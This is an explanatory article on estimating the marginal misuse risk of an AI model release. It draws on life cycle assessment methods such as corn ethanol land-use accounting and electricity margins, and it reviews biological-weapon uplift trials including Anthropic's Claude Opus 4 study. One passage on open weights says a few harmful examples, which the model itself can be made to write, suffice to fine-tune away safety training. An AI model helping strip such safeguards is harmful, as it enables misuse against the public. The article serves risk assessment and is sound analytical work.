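# How to Attribute Marginal Risk to a Single AI Model Release

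## What it means to attribute risk to one release

Releasing an AI model may make some serious harm more likely, such as a fraud, a cyberattack or, in the worst case, a biological weapon. How much more likely is hard to say, because similar models usually exist already. Suppose a laboratory is about to publish its newest model for anyone to download, and three models of about the same ability are already on the internet. Attributing risk to this release means estimating how much risk the fourth model adds.

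One answer is that the release adds no risk, since anybody who wanted such a model for a bad purpose already has one. Another is that it accounts for a quarter of whatever harm the four models cause together. Both are defensible because they answer different questions. Environmental accountants had the same disagreement in the 1990s, over electricity and other goods, and the distinctions they worked out help with AI releases too.

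### Risk and added risk

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. For example, a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people comes to ten expected deaths a year.

Absolute risk is the whole of that figure for a model, or for a set of models, with nothing subtracted. Marginal risk is a difference:

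marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Marginal risk is measured against a comparison case, called the baseline, and an estimate means little without a stated baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave an early definition for open models, which compared their misuse with that of closed models and older technology such as web search.

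Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk, because analysts can compare two cases even when they have little evidence for an absolute probability. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that this evidence is scarce because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context.

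Suppose that N people a year attempt some attack, that each succeeds with probability p, and that each success does harm H. The expected harm per year is N × p × H. If a model raises p from p₀ to p₁ without changing N or H, its marginal risk is N × (p₁ − p₀) × H. Nobody knows N with confidence, and H is a guess, but the proportional rise, p₁/p₀, doesn't depend on either. Researchers can estimate it with an uplift study, in which one group of volunteers gets the model, another gets only the internet, and both attempt a task that stands in for the dangerous one. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance due to access to a model.

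*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same advantage in a more ordinary setting, where an organisation wants to replace an existing process with an AI system. The true outcomes may arrive late, cost too much to collect or be unknowable, so *MARIA* compares the AI system with the existing process without first establishing how often either is right.

A tripled chance of success is alarming if N is 1,000 but hardly matters if N is close to zero. A model that leads new people to try also changes N, and an experiment on volunteers won't measure that change.

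### Why published weights matter

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an app or a programming interface, so it can watch for abuse, block an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

Open-weight and closed models both usually come with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A closed model can have further layers around it, such as filters on what goes in and comes out. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave those layers off and can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Most fine-tuning is harmless or useful, such as adapting a model to minority languages or medical note-taking, but it can also remove the safety training. *Frontier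 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that a small number of harmful examples is enough to do this, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them.

Removing the safeguards from the largest models still takes a lot of computing power and skill, and Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the danger there. But if just one professional team removes a model's safeguards and posts the result, amateurs can download it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it, even if it behaves well at release.

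The developer also cannot take the weights back after release, whereas it could still open a closed model later. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but copies survive on private disks and other sites. An estimate of marginal risk therefore has to be good enough before release, and it has to cover whatever strangers do with the weights afterwards.

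Specialists have not settled how much risk this openness adds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this question among the field's uncertainties, and Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with a baseline.

### A share of the total, or the change in it

Life cycle assessment (LCA) adds up the environmental effects of a product from raw material to disposal. LCAs contradicted each other almost from the start, and in the 1990s practitioners separated two questions that they had been mixing. *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Ekvall, 2020) explains both. Analysts doing attributional accounting divide an existing total among the things that contributed to it, while those doing consequential accounting estimate what changes, anywhere in the system, because of a decision.

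If a half-empty train burns 300 litres of fuel on a trip and carries 100 passengers, each passenger's equal share is three litres. But the train would have run anyway, so one more passenger adds only the fuel needed to carry their weight, perhaps a tenth of a litre. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2006) applies this reasoning to trains and planes, but calls it "very superficial" and suggests that the case against flying may rest on the average.

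The choice can bias policy. Transport researchers at the University of British Columbia's REACT Lab find that average figures systematically understate the environmental benefit of shifting travel away from private cars.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the four models together cause 40 frauds a year that would not happen if none of them existed. Suppose also that removing any single model would prevent only two of these frauds, because most fraudsters would switch to another model. Attributional accounting assigns ten frauds to each model, while consequential accounting assigns two. The attributional shares add up to the total by design, a requirement that *Attributional & Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Schaubroeck et al., 2021) calls additivity. The marginal figures don't have to add up to the total. Here they add up to eight, leaving 32 frauds that aren't attributed to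 any model.

Williams and colleagues give a legal version of the puzzle. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that its own failure to protect the worker made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable.

For a laboratory deciding whether to publish, the relevant figure is the consequential one. Schaubroeck and colleagues describe it as the difference between two plausible worlds, one with the decision and one without it, and the laboratory is choosing between two such worlds. Someone dividing up blame afterwards may reasonably want shares instead.

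The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* calls marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems, and compares it to a biological laboratory whose poor security carries a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The suspicion is fair, but the example does not count against marginal risk. If a second laboratory independently carries the same 1% chance, the first still adds 0.99 of a percentage point to the total, because an accident at one does not take the place of an accident at the other. Misuse is different because an attacker may need only one model, so a second may add little risk. The excuse the post has in mind wrongly treats accidents the same way.

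Researchers already use LCA to study AI's environmental impact. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026) reviews 61 works from 2019 to 2025 and finds that they mostly measure energy and carbon, and measure water much less consistently. The works also differ in what they include in a life cycle, and some count only the training and running of a model. Applying LCA's reasoning to misuse risk is mostly an analogy. It is loose in places because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while misuse depends on people who hide what they do and change tools when one fails.

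### What every account has to settle

Two analysts can agree on every measurement of a model and still report very different marginal risks because they made different choices about the baseline, the substitutes, the system boundary, the time horizon and how much credit to give for avoided harm.

A fixed baseline stays at one point in time, such as the world before capable AI models or the models of 2023. A moving baseline includes every model available at the time of the release, so it rises as other developers release models. If ten successive models each add one unit of risk, the tenth shows ten units against a fixed baseline set before the first, but only one against a moving baseline, as did each of the nine before it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that with a moving baseline, every model can look safe by itself while the total risk becomes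 unacceptable. A fixed baseline, however, makes the tenth developer answer for risk the other nine added. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that this could handicap a developer whose rivals take less care. (The Forum uses "marginal" only for differences from a moving baseline, though differences from a fixed one are just as marginal.) Anthropic used a fixed baseline for Claude Opus 4, people with no AI model, while company policies that consider competitors' models use a moving one.

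A substitute is another model, tool or source that would serve the same user for the same purpose. A closed model of equal skill that refuses the request is therefore not a substitute for a user who cannot get around the refusal. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for an existing risky model to cancel the added misuse risk of a second: bad actors must know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. One example of choosing substitutes is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which compares gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, with open and closed models that were already accessible.

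The system boundary separates the effects that an account includes from those it leaves out, and it should follow from the study's purpose. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain that an analyst of transport fuels may follow a single production route or include every sector linked to the product. A boundary can also exclude whole kinds of harm. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, the danger that an AI system escapes human direction, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Corn ethanol is a case where analysts moved the boundary outward to include indirect effects, which are changes caused by other people's reactions. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, is a case where it matters whether the account includes versions that other people have modified.

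In the train example, the effect of one more passenger depends on the time horizon. On the day, it is almost nothing. In the long run, as Future Earth's *Instead of Flight Shaming, Let's Be Thoughtful and Selective About All Travel* (2019) points out, many such choices change how many services run. If the operator adds a train that burns 300 litres of fuel per trip for every 100 new regulars, each newcomer has a one-in-a-hundred chance of triggering the extra train. The expected effect is three litres a trip, the same as an equal share of the fuel. Ekvall makes the same calculation for electricity, multiplying the small chance of prompting a new power plant by the plant's size to get one unit of new capacity for each unit of extra demand. He also concedes that the choice of horizon is subjective.

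The risk attributed to an AI release depends heavily on its lead time, which is how long the model stays ahead of the best substitute available to the same users. If a model enables two extra frauds a month and an equal substitute arrives after six months, the release has added 12 frauds, even if people go on misusing it for years. Measuring over a longer period also captures slower effects, such as a rival publishing sooner because this laboratory did. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2026 with a lead of months, illustrates the choice between a shorter and a longer period.

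Consequential accounting can also count the harm that a release prevents, which can make the total negative. Ekvall's example is a Swedish plant that burns fuel to heat homes and also generates electricity, which raises its own emissions but lowers those of other power stations. Supporters of corn ethanol similarly count the petrol it replaces. With open weights, the credit would be for helping defenders, who can run a model on their own machines to find and fix security holes. Bengio and colleagues consider the balance between attack and defence uncertain, so the size of the credit is uncertain too. But if three similar models already give attackers nearly everything the fourth would, they also give defenders nearly everything, so a laboratory that discounts the harm for substitutes has to discount the benefit in the same way.

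## Corn ethanol: how consequential accounting came to count indirect effects

Fuel ethanol is an alcohol made from fermented sugar or starch, which in the United States comes mostly from corn. In 2007 Congress expanded the Renewable Fuel Standard, which requires fuel suppliers to blend a minimum volume of biofuel into what they sell. Part of the case for the rule was that ethanol warms the climate less than petrol. Most life-cycle assessments (LCAs) supported this, though they found only a modest saving for corn ethanol. In 2008 a group of researchers widened the system boundary to include how farmers in other countries would respond, and found that corn ethanol warms the climate more than petrol. An estimate of an AI release's marginal risk likewise has to count how others respond to the release.

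### One fuel, two answers

Before 2008, analysts usually added up the emissions from growing the corn, distilling it and burning the fuel, then subtracted the carbon dioxide the corn had absorbed. A common tool for this calculation is GREET, a model from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory. Under GREET's default assumptions for 2015, emissions from corn ethanol were 20% lower than those from petrol.

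*Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases* (Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues, 2008) argued that the subtraction was one-sided, because it credited ethanol with the benefit of using land for fuel but ignored how the land was used before. If a field's corn goes to a distillery instead of a cattle farm, the cattle still need feed. The price of corn rises, and farmers somewhere plough up forest or grassland to grow more, which releases the carbon in the plants and soil. The paper kept nearly all of GREET's figures and added emissions from land-use change.

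| Grams of CO₂ equivalent per megajoule of fuel | Petrol | Corn ethanol, without land-use change | Corn ethanol, with land-use change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing the corn or extracting the oil | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Refining | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Burning the fuel | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| Carbon the crop absorbed | 0 | −62 | −62 |
| Land-use change, spread over 30 years | not counted | not counted | 104 |
| **Total** (rounded separately) | 92 | 74 | 177 |
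| Difference from petrol | | −20% | +93% |

The new line alone is larger than petrol's total, so ethanol would have come out worse than petrol over 30 years even if growing, distilling and burning the corn had caused no emissions.

### Working outward from the decision

The method behind the new line was already a few years old. Ekvall and Weidema (2004), in *System boundaries and input data in consequential life cycle inventory analysis*, describe it as "a model of causal relationships originating at the decision at hand". A traditional LCA traces materials from extraction to waste, while a consequential LCA traces the effects of a decision, including those far removed from the product. A newly cleared field in Brazil belongs in the account if an ethanol distillery's purchases led someone to clear it, even though distilleries buy nothing from that field.

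The analyst starts by stating the decision and what would happen without it. Searchinger and colleagues compared two scenarios for 2016, one with the ethanol production that forecasters expected and one with 56 billion litres more. Their result applies to that increase, and not necessarily to the ethanol already on sale in 2008, although they found that land-use emissions per megajoule were only 10% lower with a smaller increase of 30.6 billion litres.

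Next the analyst works out how demand shifts. The extra ethanol uses the corn from 12.8 million hectares of US cropland. Most of that corn would have fed livestock, so feed buyers now need another source.

The hardest part of the method is identifying the right supplier. A consequential study needs the marginal supplier, the one that responds to a change in demand. An attributional study would use the average supplier, but that average includes many producers who won't respond. Bo Weidema, a Danish LCA researcher, developed a procedure for identifying the marginal supplier, and the Danish EPA's *Market information in life cycle assessment* (2003) gives the background to his guidelines.

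In Weidema's procedure, the analyst first fixes the time horizon and asks whether the change affects one particular supplier, perhaps because of a contract, or a whole market. For a whole market, the analyst then checks the trend. If the market is growing, or shrinking more slowly than its equipment wears out, producers keep investing in new capacity, and extra demand leads them to build a little more of whatever is cheapest to build. If the market is shrinking faster than that, nobody is building, so extra demand keeps the least competitive old plant open for longer.

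The analyst also excludes every supplier that can't respond to a change in demand. A country that has already dammed all its suitable rivers won't produce more hydropower because electricity demand rises. Similarly, soybean farmers' sales of feed won't raise the supply of a by-product whose volume depends on another market. The cheapest supplier may therefore be irrelevant, however large its market share.

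For corn, Searchinger and colleagues used a computer model of world agriculture for this step. It projected that prices would rise by 40% for corn, 20% for soybeans and 17% for wheat, and that US corn exports would be 62% lower than they would otherwise have been. Farmers elsewhere would make up much of the difference, often on land with lower yields. Farmers worldwide would bring 10.8 million more hectares into cultivation, including 2.8 million in Brazil, 2.3 million in China and India, and 2.2 million in the United States.

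Following substitution further reveals effects outside the fuel's supply chain. Higher prices make some people eat less, so farmers don't replace all of the diverted grain. In the model, world meat consumption falls by 0.9% and dairy by 0.6%, and about half of that effect consists of poorer diets in developing countries. The drop in consumption lowers emissions, so it counts in ethanol's favour, though Searchinger and colleagues point out that it is probably not a benefit anyone wants. A consequential account of one harm can therefore record a different harm as a saving, and the analyst has to notice this because the total won't show it.

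Substitution can also defeat a rule that covers only direct effects. Suppose a government bans biofuel made from crops grown on newly cleared land. Distilleries can comply by buying corn from existing fields, while other farmers clear land to replace that corn. Searchinger and colleagues expected such a rule to achieve little and recommended making biofuel from waste.

Consequential accounting also counts the products that a decision displaces. A distillery uses only the starch in the corn, and the rest, called dry distillers' grains, is good animal feed. An attributional analyst would usually split the distillery's emissions between fuel and feed by weight, energy or price. A consequential analyst instead gives ethanol credit for the feed that farmers no longer have to grow, a technique that Ekvall and Weidema call system expansion. In the 2008 study, the by-product replaces about a third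 of the feed that ethanol production diverts.

Finally, the analyst chooses a time horizon, which matters because land clearing releases most of its carbon at once, while ethanol saves a little each year. Searchinger and colleagues estimate that clearing releases 351 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent per hectare on average. Each hectare of corn diverted to ethanol leads to about 0.84 hectares of clearing, and so to an initial release of roughly 296 tonnes. The ethanol from that hectare then saves 1.8 tonnes a year compared with petrol, which would take about 165 years to offset the release. Searchinger and colleagues calculate 167 years from unrounded numbers.

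They reported results over 30 years because emission cuts in that period matter most for avoiding irreversible damage and because people saw ethanol as a bridge to better technology. These are policy reasons, and someone with other priorities could choose another period. Spreading the same emissions from land-use change over 100 years of production instead of 30 lowers them from 104 grams to 31, and ethanol's total from 177 grams to 105. Ethanol is then 14% worse than petrol instead of 93% worse.

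### The plant that runs tonight and the plant that gets built

The marginal supplier also depends on how long suppliers have to adjust. When someone switches on an electric heater tonight, for example, the grid operator has to get the power from an existing plant with spare capacity, often one that burns gas. This is the short-run margin. If a million households install heaters and use them every winter, investors build new plants or keep old ones open, and these make up the long-run margin. The two margins can have very different emissions.

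GHG Protocol writes standards that companies use to report greenhouse gas emissions. Its *Public Consultation* (2025) on electricity uses the terms operating margin and build margin, and gives the example of a company that installs solar panels. At first a nearby gas plant runs less, which avoids about 800 pounds of CO₂ for each megawatt-hour of solar power. If the panels keep producing for years, a coal plant may be able to close, which would avoid about 2,000 pounds per megawatt-hour.

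Combining the two into a single estimate requires a weight for each. The UN's Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon-credit scheme, gives the build margin a default weight of a quarter for wind and solar projects, so each megawatt-hour in the example would avoid 1,100 pounds. GHG Protocol's older guidelines suggest a half for such projects when precise data are missing, which raises the estimate to 1,400 pounds for the same panels on the same grid.

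Gagnon and Cole (2022), in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, tested how much the choice matters. They added 31 patterns of extra electricity use, some mostly by day and some mostly at night, one at a time to a model of the US grid over 20 years. They checked how well three simple emission rates predicted the model's results. The typical error was 131 kilograms per megawatt-hour for the long-run marginal rate, 201 for the grid average and 476 for the short-run marginal rate. The short-run rate did badly because it left out the wind and solar farms that new demand would lead investors to build.

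The average rate did better than the short-run rate by luck. It wrongly counted existing hydropower and nuclear plants as meeting part of the new demand, but it also underestimated new wind and solar, and the errors roughly cancelled out. Gagnon and Cole warn against expecting this elsewhere. The long-run rate and the results it had to predict both came from the same model of the grid, so their test shows that the rate summarises that model well, but not whether the real grid will behave like the model.

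Short-run and long-run estimates for electric cars show a similar gap. *Are EVs Cleaner Than We Think?* (Bhandarkar, Luo and colleagues, 2025) models 780,000 extra electric cars in the western United States. Charging them adds about 0.51 tonnes of CO₂ per megawatt-hour on the short-run margin but only 0.17 on the long-run margin. When the extra cars are all in Colorado, the long-run figure is negative, because the added demand leads to enough new wind and solar in the model to displace some coal and gas.

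Some companies already sell software that times charging to avoid high short-run emissions. Bhandarkar and colleagues found that this could raise emissions compared with charging when power is cheap. An analyst who considers only the grid's first reaction can therefore recommend the wrong action, even after measuring that reaction correctly. Bhandarkar and colleagues also note that nobody can observe the consequence of a large change in demand, because that would require seeing the grid both with and without the change.

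An AI release also has both margins. On the day a lab withholds a model, someone who wanted to misuse it turns to whatever else is already available. Over a year or two, withholding it may also change which models other labs train and publish.

### How the land-use figure fell

The estimate of 104 grams did not last. Reruns of a modified version of the same agricultural model gave payback periods from 31 to 180 years, depending on assumptions such as how quickly yields grow. Searchinger and colleagues had themselves tested an optimistic case in which higher yields supplied a fifth of the replacement grain, each cleared hectare released half as much carbon, and better technology doubled ethanol's direct saving to 40%. Under those assumptions, the payback time dropped to 34 years.

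Hertel and colleagues (2010) used GTAP, Purdue University's model of world trade, and estimated 27 grams per megajoule, about a quarter of the 2008 figure. Their estimate was lower mainly because they expected farmers to clear less land. They calculated that by-products and reactions to higher prices would make the newly cultivated area 72% smaller than the area diverted to ethanol, compared with 16% smaller in the 2008 study.

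California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard scores each fuel on its emissions, so the state needed a single land-use value for corn ethanol. Its Air Resources Board used GTAP to set that value at 30 grams in 2009, and lowered it to 19.8 in 2015.

On the 2008 figures, ethanol emits 18 grams less than petrol before land-use change is counted, so it is worse than petrol only if land-use change adds more than 18 grams. Hertel's estimate of 27 grams and California's original 30 still make ethanol worse. At 19.8 grams, the two fuels are almost level. The real break-even point has moved, because California calculates direct emissions in its own way and distilleries have become more efficient since 2008. The estimated indirect effect had fallen by four-fifths but not to zero, and whether ethanol was better or worse than petrol now depended on a few grams.

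Later versions of GTAP gave even lower values. Its developers had changed the model's assumptions about how much farmers raise yields when prices go up, and how readily they plant a second crop or bring back idle fields before clearing new ones. Malins, Plevin and Edwards (2020) argued that the evidence for several of these changes was weak, and the developers published a rebuttal. The dispute is hard to settle because each side can defend its assumptions as plausible, and small changes to them change the result a lot.

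In *Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022), Lark and co-authors estimated the expanded rule's effects after the fact, combining records of prices and land use from 2008 to 2016 with statistical models of what would have happened without it. They estimated that the rule raised corn prices by 30% and increased US cropland by 2.1 million hectares, or 2.4%. They found that emissions from this US land alone were enough to make ethanol no less carbon-intensive than petrol, and probably at least 24% more so.

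This supports the direction of the 2008 result, though the penalty is much smaller than 93%. Even with hindsight, the figure is partly an estimate, because Lark and co-authors had data on what happened with the rule in place but had to model what would have happened without it. Researchers from Argonne, Purdue and elsewhere disputed how much of the new cropland the study attributed to the rule and how much carbon it assigned to each hectare.

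### Whether shares mislead policy

The dispute over ethanol led to a more general one about which kind of LCA governments should use. In the *Journal of Industrial Ecology*, Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2014) argued that attributional figures mislead policy makers. They criticised the common practice of concluding that switching to a biofuel will cut emissions by, say, 20% because its attributional footprint is 20% smaller than petrol's.

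The conclusion doesn't follow, because it assumes that each unit of biofuel replaces one unit of petrol and that nothing else changes. Extra fuel lowers the price of fuel, so some of the biofuel adds to total fuel use instead of replacing petrol. Crop prices also change, and a national programme may have effects that a single tank of ethanol doesn't. An attributional footprint describes a product as it stands, so it leaves out these effects. Plevin and colleagues considered consequential LCA better in concept, but granted that its results are uncertain, depend on the scenario and can't give a definitive figure for what a policy will do.

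*Is Attributional Life Cycle Assessment Misleading in Policy-Making* (2014), a feature from the journal's publisher, judged that the argument applied equally outside energy. The argument also drew several replies. Dale and Kim asked whether anyone could test the predictions of consequential LCA in the real world. Suh and Yang objected that consequential studies rely on simplifications too, so setting out to model consequences doesn't guarantee getting them right. Brandão and colleagues, and Hertwich separately, argued that attributional studies still have a role.

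The ethanol estimates support the complaint about models, since two teams of competent economists asked nearly the same question and one answer was four times the other. An attributional footprint is usually easier to reproduce, but that is a poor reason to use one for a decision. It leaves out land clearing, which amounts to counting it as zero, and all the estimates above, even the low ones, suggest that zero is wrong.

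Additivity is a stronger argument for attributional accounting. A government measuring its national emissions needs figures that sum to the total, as would anyone dividing a total risk among AI developers. Brander (2021) argues in *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of* that the two methods serve fundamentally different purposes and that using the wrong one leads to bad decisions. On that view, Plevin and colleagues were right about policy choices, though LCAs also have other uses, as their critics said.

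GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026) proposes that companies report their inventory, which is attributional, separately from a statement of the impacts of their actions, which is consequential. It explains why an inventory can't also show those impacts. A company's reported emissions may fall because a regulator cleaned up the grid, although the company did nothing. They may also fall because the company switched from fossil to plant-based products, while the extra demand for crops causes deforestation elsewhere, the same kind of indirect effect as with corn ethanol.

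The proposal is still a draft. GHG Protocol received almost 500 responses to the white paper, and public consultation on a full standard will follow in the second quarter of 2027. It plans to publish the final version jointly with the International Organization for Standardization in late 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). Until then, it advises companies not to subtract one kind of figure from the other.

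The details of consequential accounting remain contentious. GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) summarises 185 responses to the earlier consultation on electricity. Of the 133 respondents who gave a view on the proposed formula, 63% rejected it, many because it needs hourly data. Others complained that it counted the emissions a project avoids but left out the emissions from a company's electricity use. A few warned that a utility, a buyer and a battery owner might all claim the same avoided tonne of emissions.

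Some respondents also raised a problem with recalculating the baseline every year. If a project helps clean up the grid, the baseline gets cleaner too, and the project's benefit appears to shrink. Several suggested fixing the baseline at the start. A moving baseline likewise makes the added risk of successive AI releases appear to shrink.

Before a company can claim any avoided emissions, it also has to show that its project would not have gone ahead anyway, which carbon accountants call additionality. For example, a solar farm that the law already requires fails this test. GHG Protocol's project guidance says that no level of strictness is technically correct. Lenient tests credit projects that would have happened anyway, while strict tests reject some that made a difference. An AI laboratory should also have to show evidence if it says a rival would have published the same model anyway,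 because it too is making a claim about what would have happened without its decision, although the laboratory gains if its action made no difference.

### The same steps for a model release

The same steps apply to AI, except that a model release adds to supply, while more ethanol adds to demand for corn. Instead of looking for the supplier that meets the extra demand, the analyst looks for what the misuser would have used without the release. Reactions to a release are harder to model because no price links the model to its alternatives the way corn prices link Iowa to Brazil.

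| Step | Corn ethanol | Model release |
|---|---|---|
| State the decision | 56 billion litres more than forecast for 2016 | Publish the weights now, compared with waiting or offering only a closed model |
| Find what shifts | Corn from 12.8 million hectares leaves the feed market | Some people who want to do harm switch to the new model, and others try for the first time |
| Identify the marginal supplier | Farmers who clear new land | The model, tool or expert that each misuser would otherwise have used |
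| Follow substitution | Higher prices, lower US exports, less meat eaten | Outsiders modify the model, and rivals change what they publish and when |
| Credit displaced products | Animal feed from the distillery, and petrol | Attacks that defenders prevent with the model and could not have prevented with existing ones |
| Choose a horizon | 30 years | The model's lead time, or longer if slower reactions count |

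## Claude Opus 4 in 2025: comparison with people who have no AI model

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a closed model, with stronger safeguards than on any earlier model. Anthropic could not rule out from its tests that the model would significantly help novices make biological weapons. The most direct test compared people who had the model with people who had only the internet. Anthropic in effect assumed that people without Claude Opus 4 would use a search engine instead, although several other companies already offered capable models.

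### What counts as significant help

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules that bases safeguards on what a model can do. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the threshold that mattered for Opus 4. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The policy requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that reach this threshold. These include tighter security against theft of the model's weights, and separate AI models, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers.

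Whether help is significant depends on what people could do without it. In the system card for Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic measured success against what people could achieve with "tools available in 2023". To represent this baseline, its trial used a control group that had the internet but no AI model.

This baseline suits the threshold. Someone with a science degree usually can't make a biological weapon, because the work takes a lot of knowledge and skill and tends to fail at one or two difficult steps. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI removes that barrier, so it compared people using Opus 4 with people who had no AI model. If the control group had used another company's model, the trial would have measured only whether Opus 4 helped more than that model.

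### The planning trial

Anthropic hired outside participants, in groups of 8 to 10, and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. Another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, and a third had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same release. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric that covered the main steps.

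| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 points | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.53 |

In its threat analysis, Anthropic estimated that the risk would stay acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8, and that a ratio of 5 or more, or a gain of 80 percentage points, would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

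The margins of error support that caution, because the range for the ratio includes 2.8 under either reading of the 13 points. If they measure how much individuals varied, a group of nine gives a range of roughly 2.1 to 3.0. If they measure the uncertainty of the averages, the range is more like 1.1 to 3.9.

Because the control group scored 25%, the trial also could not have put Opus 4 above the upper line. Even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high as the control group, a gain of 75 percentage points. The trial was inconclusive, and the only other possible outcome was to clear the model.

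A ratio of scores also doesn't show how much more often attacks would succeed. Every participant made at least one critical error, so even a high-scoring plan might have had no chance of working as written. Anthropic called written trials much weaker proxies for real attempts, which also depend on practical skill, materials and persistence. Estimating expected deaths from such a ratio requires further assumptions, including how many people would try.

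Besides the trial, biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model over three days. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic also ran two automated tests of long virology tasks. It considered a model cleared if it scored below 50%, and took a score above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one test and 72% on the other, counting five attempts at each.

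None of this established that Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards. After Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous model, Anthropic had decided to put them on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet shown that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they were required and to start finding their faults. When it released Opus 4, it was still working out whether the model needed them, and said it might go back to the older ones. Using safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary does fairly little harm, because an unneeded classifier blocks some legitimate questions and uses some extra computing power, and the developer of a closed model can switch it off later.

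### Other trials

Four other trials compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) came from RAND, an American research institute. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) tested GPT-4. The other two trials appeared in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) put novices in a laboratory.

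| Trial | Participants | Task | AI models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people of mixed expertise, in teams | Planning an attack | Two public models, with safeguards | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 people with PhDs and 50 students | Written answers about creating a biological threat | GPT-4, with fewer refusals | Accuracy up by 0.88 points out of 10 for PhDs and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
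| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours | Several from 2025 | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Several from mid-2025, without safety classifiers | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |

The laboratory trial was the largest and longest of its kind. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method, choose materials from a list and do the work themselves. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI. The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks. Only nine people did, four with AI and five without.

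Zhang and colleagues used a less uniform design. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with a scientific background typically did one task each, under one condition. Experts' scores were available for four sets of problems, and novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet on three of them.

Researchers are also using this design outside biology. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

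### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between Zhang's and Hong's results comes from the task, since participants in both studies had many of the same models, including Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. AI made Zhang's participants about four times as accurate on tasks done at a computer, but it made no clear difference to whether Hong's finished their laboratory work. Laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn by practising or by watching someone else. Both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

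Bad advice mattered too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. One of the core tasks began with a choice that people could make at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and a method that could work. Twelve of them completed the task. That is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so the practical part was perhaps less of an obstacle than it had seemed. (The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, in which case 41% is too high for the rest.)

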